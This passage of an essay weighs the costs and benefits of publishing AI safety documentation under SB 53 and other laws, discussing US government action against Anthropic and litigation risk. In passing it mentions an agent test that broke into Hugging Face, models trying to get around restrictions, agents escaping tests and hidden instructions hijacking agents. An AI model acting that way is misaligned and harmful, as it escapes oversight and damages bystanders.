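| EU AI Act | Model documentation, plus risk assessments for the most powerful models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commitments in the code count when the Commission sets a fine |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | $1 million per violation | None |
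| RAISE Act | Safety protocols and incident reports | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

A company that published a safety framework in 2024 could point out that others had none. In 2026, SB 53 requires every large developer it covers to have one, so customers and officials can no longer distinguish these developers by whether they have a framework. Any reward now has to come from what the framework and reports contain.

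SB 53 lists topics that developers must cover but sets no minimum length and names no particular tests, so a developer could summarise its risk assessment in a few pages or in 100. In a report for the state that preceded the law, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included independent checks. The law protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports, as they proposed, but it doesn't require an outside audit that would give the state a basis for rating one developer's report above another's.

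SB 53 may discourage detail. It requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a specific promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose one company promises to "test models thoroughly before release", and another promises three weeks of tests by two outside teams. If both test for two weeks with one team, only the second has clearly broken its promise. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong.

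The law reduces the legal risk of disclosure by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain the gaps and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, so developers needn't fear, as suppliers of city fact sheets did, that such requests will expose what they submit. These protections make disclosure less risky for developers without making it profitable.

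The penalties are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that cared only about avoiding fines would write the least detailed report that complied, and might not worry much if the report fell slightly short. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### Washington's treatment of Anthropic

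On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the decision. The models became available again on 1 July.

The 319-page card didn't prevent the withdrawal, which lasted about 19 days. If the two models would have added 10% to Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, the withdrawal cost the company about $240 million in sales, nearly as much as the two-week launch delay in the break-even example.

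This episode doesn't show whether the card helped or hurt Anthropic. Officials may have restored the models sooner because Anthropic could show them detailed test results, or they may have found reasons for concern in the card's account of what the models can do. Even if technical evidence did help, the staff who flew to Washington could have presented it without publishing any of it.

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk. After the export controls, Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have removed the company. Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department, but his post shows how readily officials connected the two disputes.

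OpenAI provides a rough comparison. It also publishes long system cards, but it was on much better terms with the administration. That summer it limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which was a milder restriction than an order to withdraw a product already on sale. Political relations could explain the difference, since the two companies' documentation was broadly similar, but so could differences between the models or the fact that OpenAI's had not yet been released.

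In the earlier dispute, a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, Nolan reports, although a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The district court's ruling concerned what Anthropic had said and refused to do. A company that published equally thorough system cards without taking a public position on surveillance or weapons might have avoided the dispute.

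Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", and it lists Amodei's reputation among its risks. Companies put almost any plausible problem in a prospectus, so this isn't a forecast. Still, the warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reputation for safety reliably earns goodwill.

In practice, safety documentation is hard to separate from advocacy. A card that raises a company's estimate of catastrophic risk also gives lawmakers a reason to regulate, so officials who dislike AI regulation may read it as lobbying, while those who favour regulation may admire its honesty. The same document can therefore gain goodwill under one government and lose it under the next, which makes that goodwill a poor basis for a long-term commercial plan.

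### Early access to new models

An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. An October article in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that the export controls and the request to OpenAI have made the framework a licensing system in practice.

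If that is right, documentation could be worth a lot to American developers. Suppose officials delay the release of a model that would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, and clear test results let them finish their review a week sooner. The extra week would bring in about $128 million in sales and $14 million in profit, more than the $10 million assumed for preparing the documents. The results would not bring the release forward if the government's review ran alongside the developer's own testing and finished first.

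A developer can't plan for this benefit, because it doesn't know what officials look for. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials might read the safety results closely, rely on their own tests, or give most weight to a company's political standing.

A developer would give the government any documents that help before publishing the public card. It might reuse much of the material, but the time saved would come from the private version.

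### Warnings as evidence in court

A developer's public statements can be used against it in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's unfair business practices laws. According to *Claims Journal*, their case cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

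The five defendants have published very different amounts about safety, but the nonprofits sued them all. The warnings the nonprofits cite also come from executives, who could have given the same warnings in interviews even if the companies had never published a system card.

California sued OpenAI four days later over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In a case like this, an earlier system card that reports a model's skill at hacking, or its attempts to get around restrictions, helps the plaintiff show that the company knew what might happen. OpenAI also called the break-in a "warning shot", which a plaintiff could cite to argue that worse incidents are foreseeable.

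Documents can help the defence as well, if the company acted on them. American courts often judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Detailed risk records can help or hurt a developer, depending on what it did about the risks. Suppose its records put the chance of an agent escaping a test at 5% and the likely damage at $100 million, for an expected harm of $5 million. If better isolation would have cost $2 million and the developer didn't pay for it, the records are evidence against it. If it did pay, and an agent escaped by some unexpected route, the same records are evidence that it took reasonable care.

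Testing without publishing the results protects a developer less than it might expect, because plaintiffs in American lawsuits can demand internal records. Skipping the tests would leave no results to demand, but a court could treat that as negligence too, and it would be difficult to reconcile with SB 53. Publishing mainly affects how easily plaintiffs can find the evidence and how early they decide to sue.

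Clear warnings can also protect a developer against claims from its own customers. If a system card reports how often hidden instructions hijack an agent, a bank that gave the agent access to every account will find it harder to argue that it wasn't warned. A prominent sentence in the user guide would probably protect the developer better than a paragraph deep in a long system card. Neither would help much against a claim from a bystander such as Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no chance to act on a warning.

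Securities law gives the clearest reward for disclosing more, because investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk. Anthropic's prospectus concedes that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have bypassed them before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The prospectus also acknowledges that Anthropic's most capable models could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. An investor who loses money after such misuse will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid the danger.

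The same sentences could help someone injured in the incident prove that Anthropic had known about the danger. The company's lawyers presumably saw this and decided that leaving them out was the greater risk. A system card offers no equivalent protection against investor lawsuits unless its main findings also appear in the prospectus, and investors would have grounds to sue if the card contradicted the prospectus.
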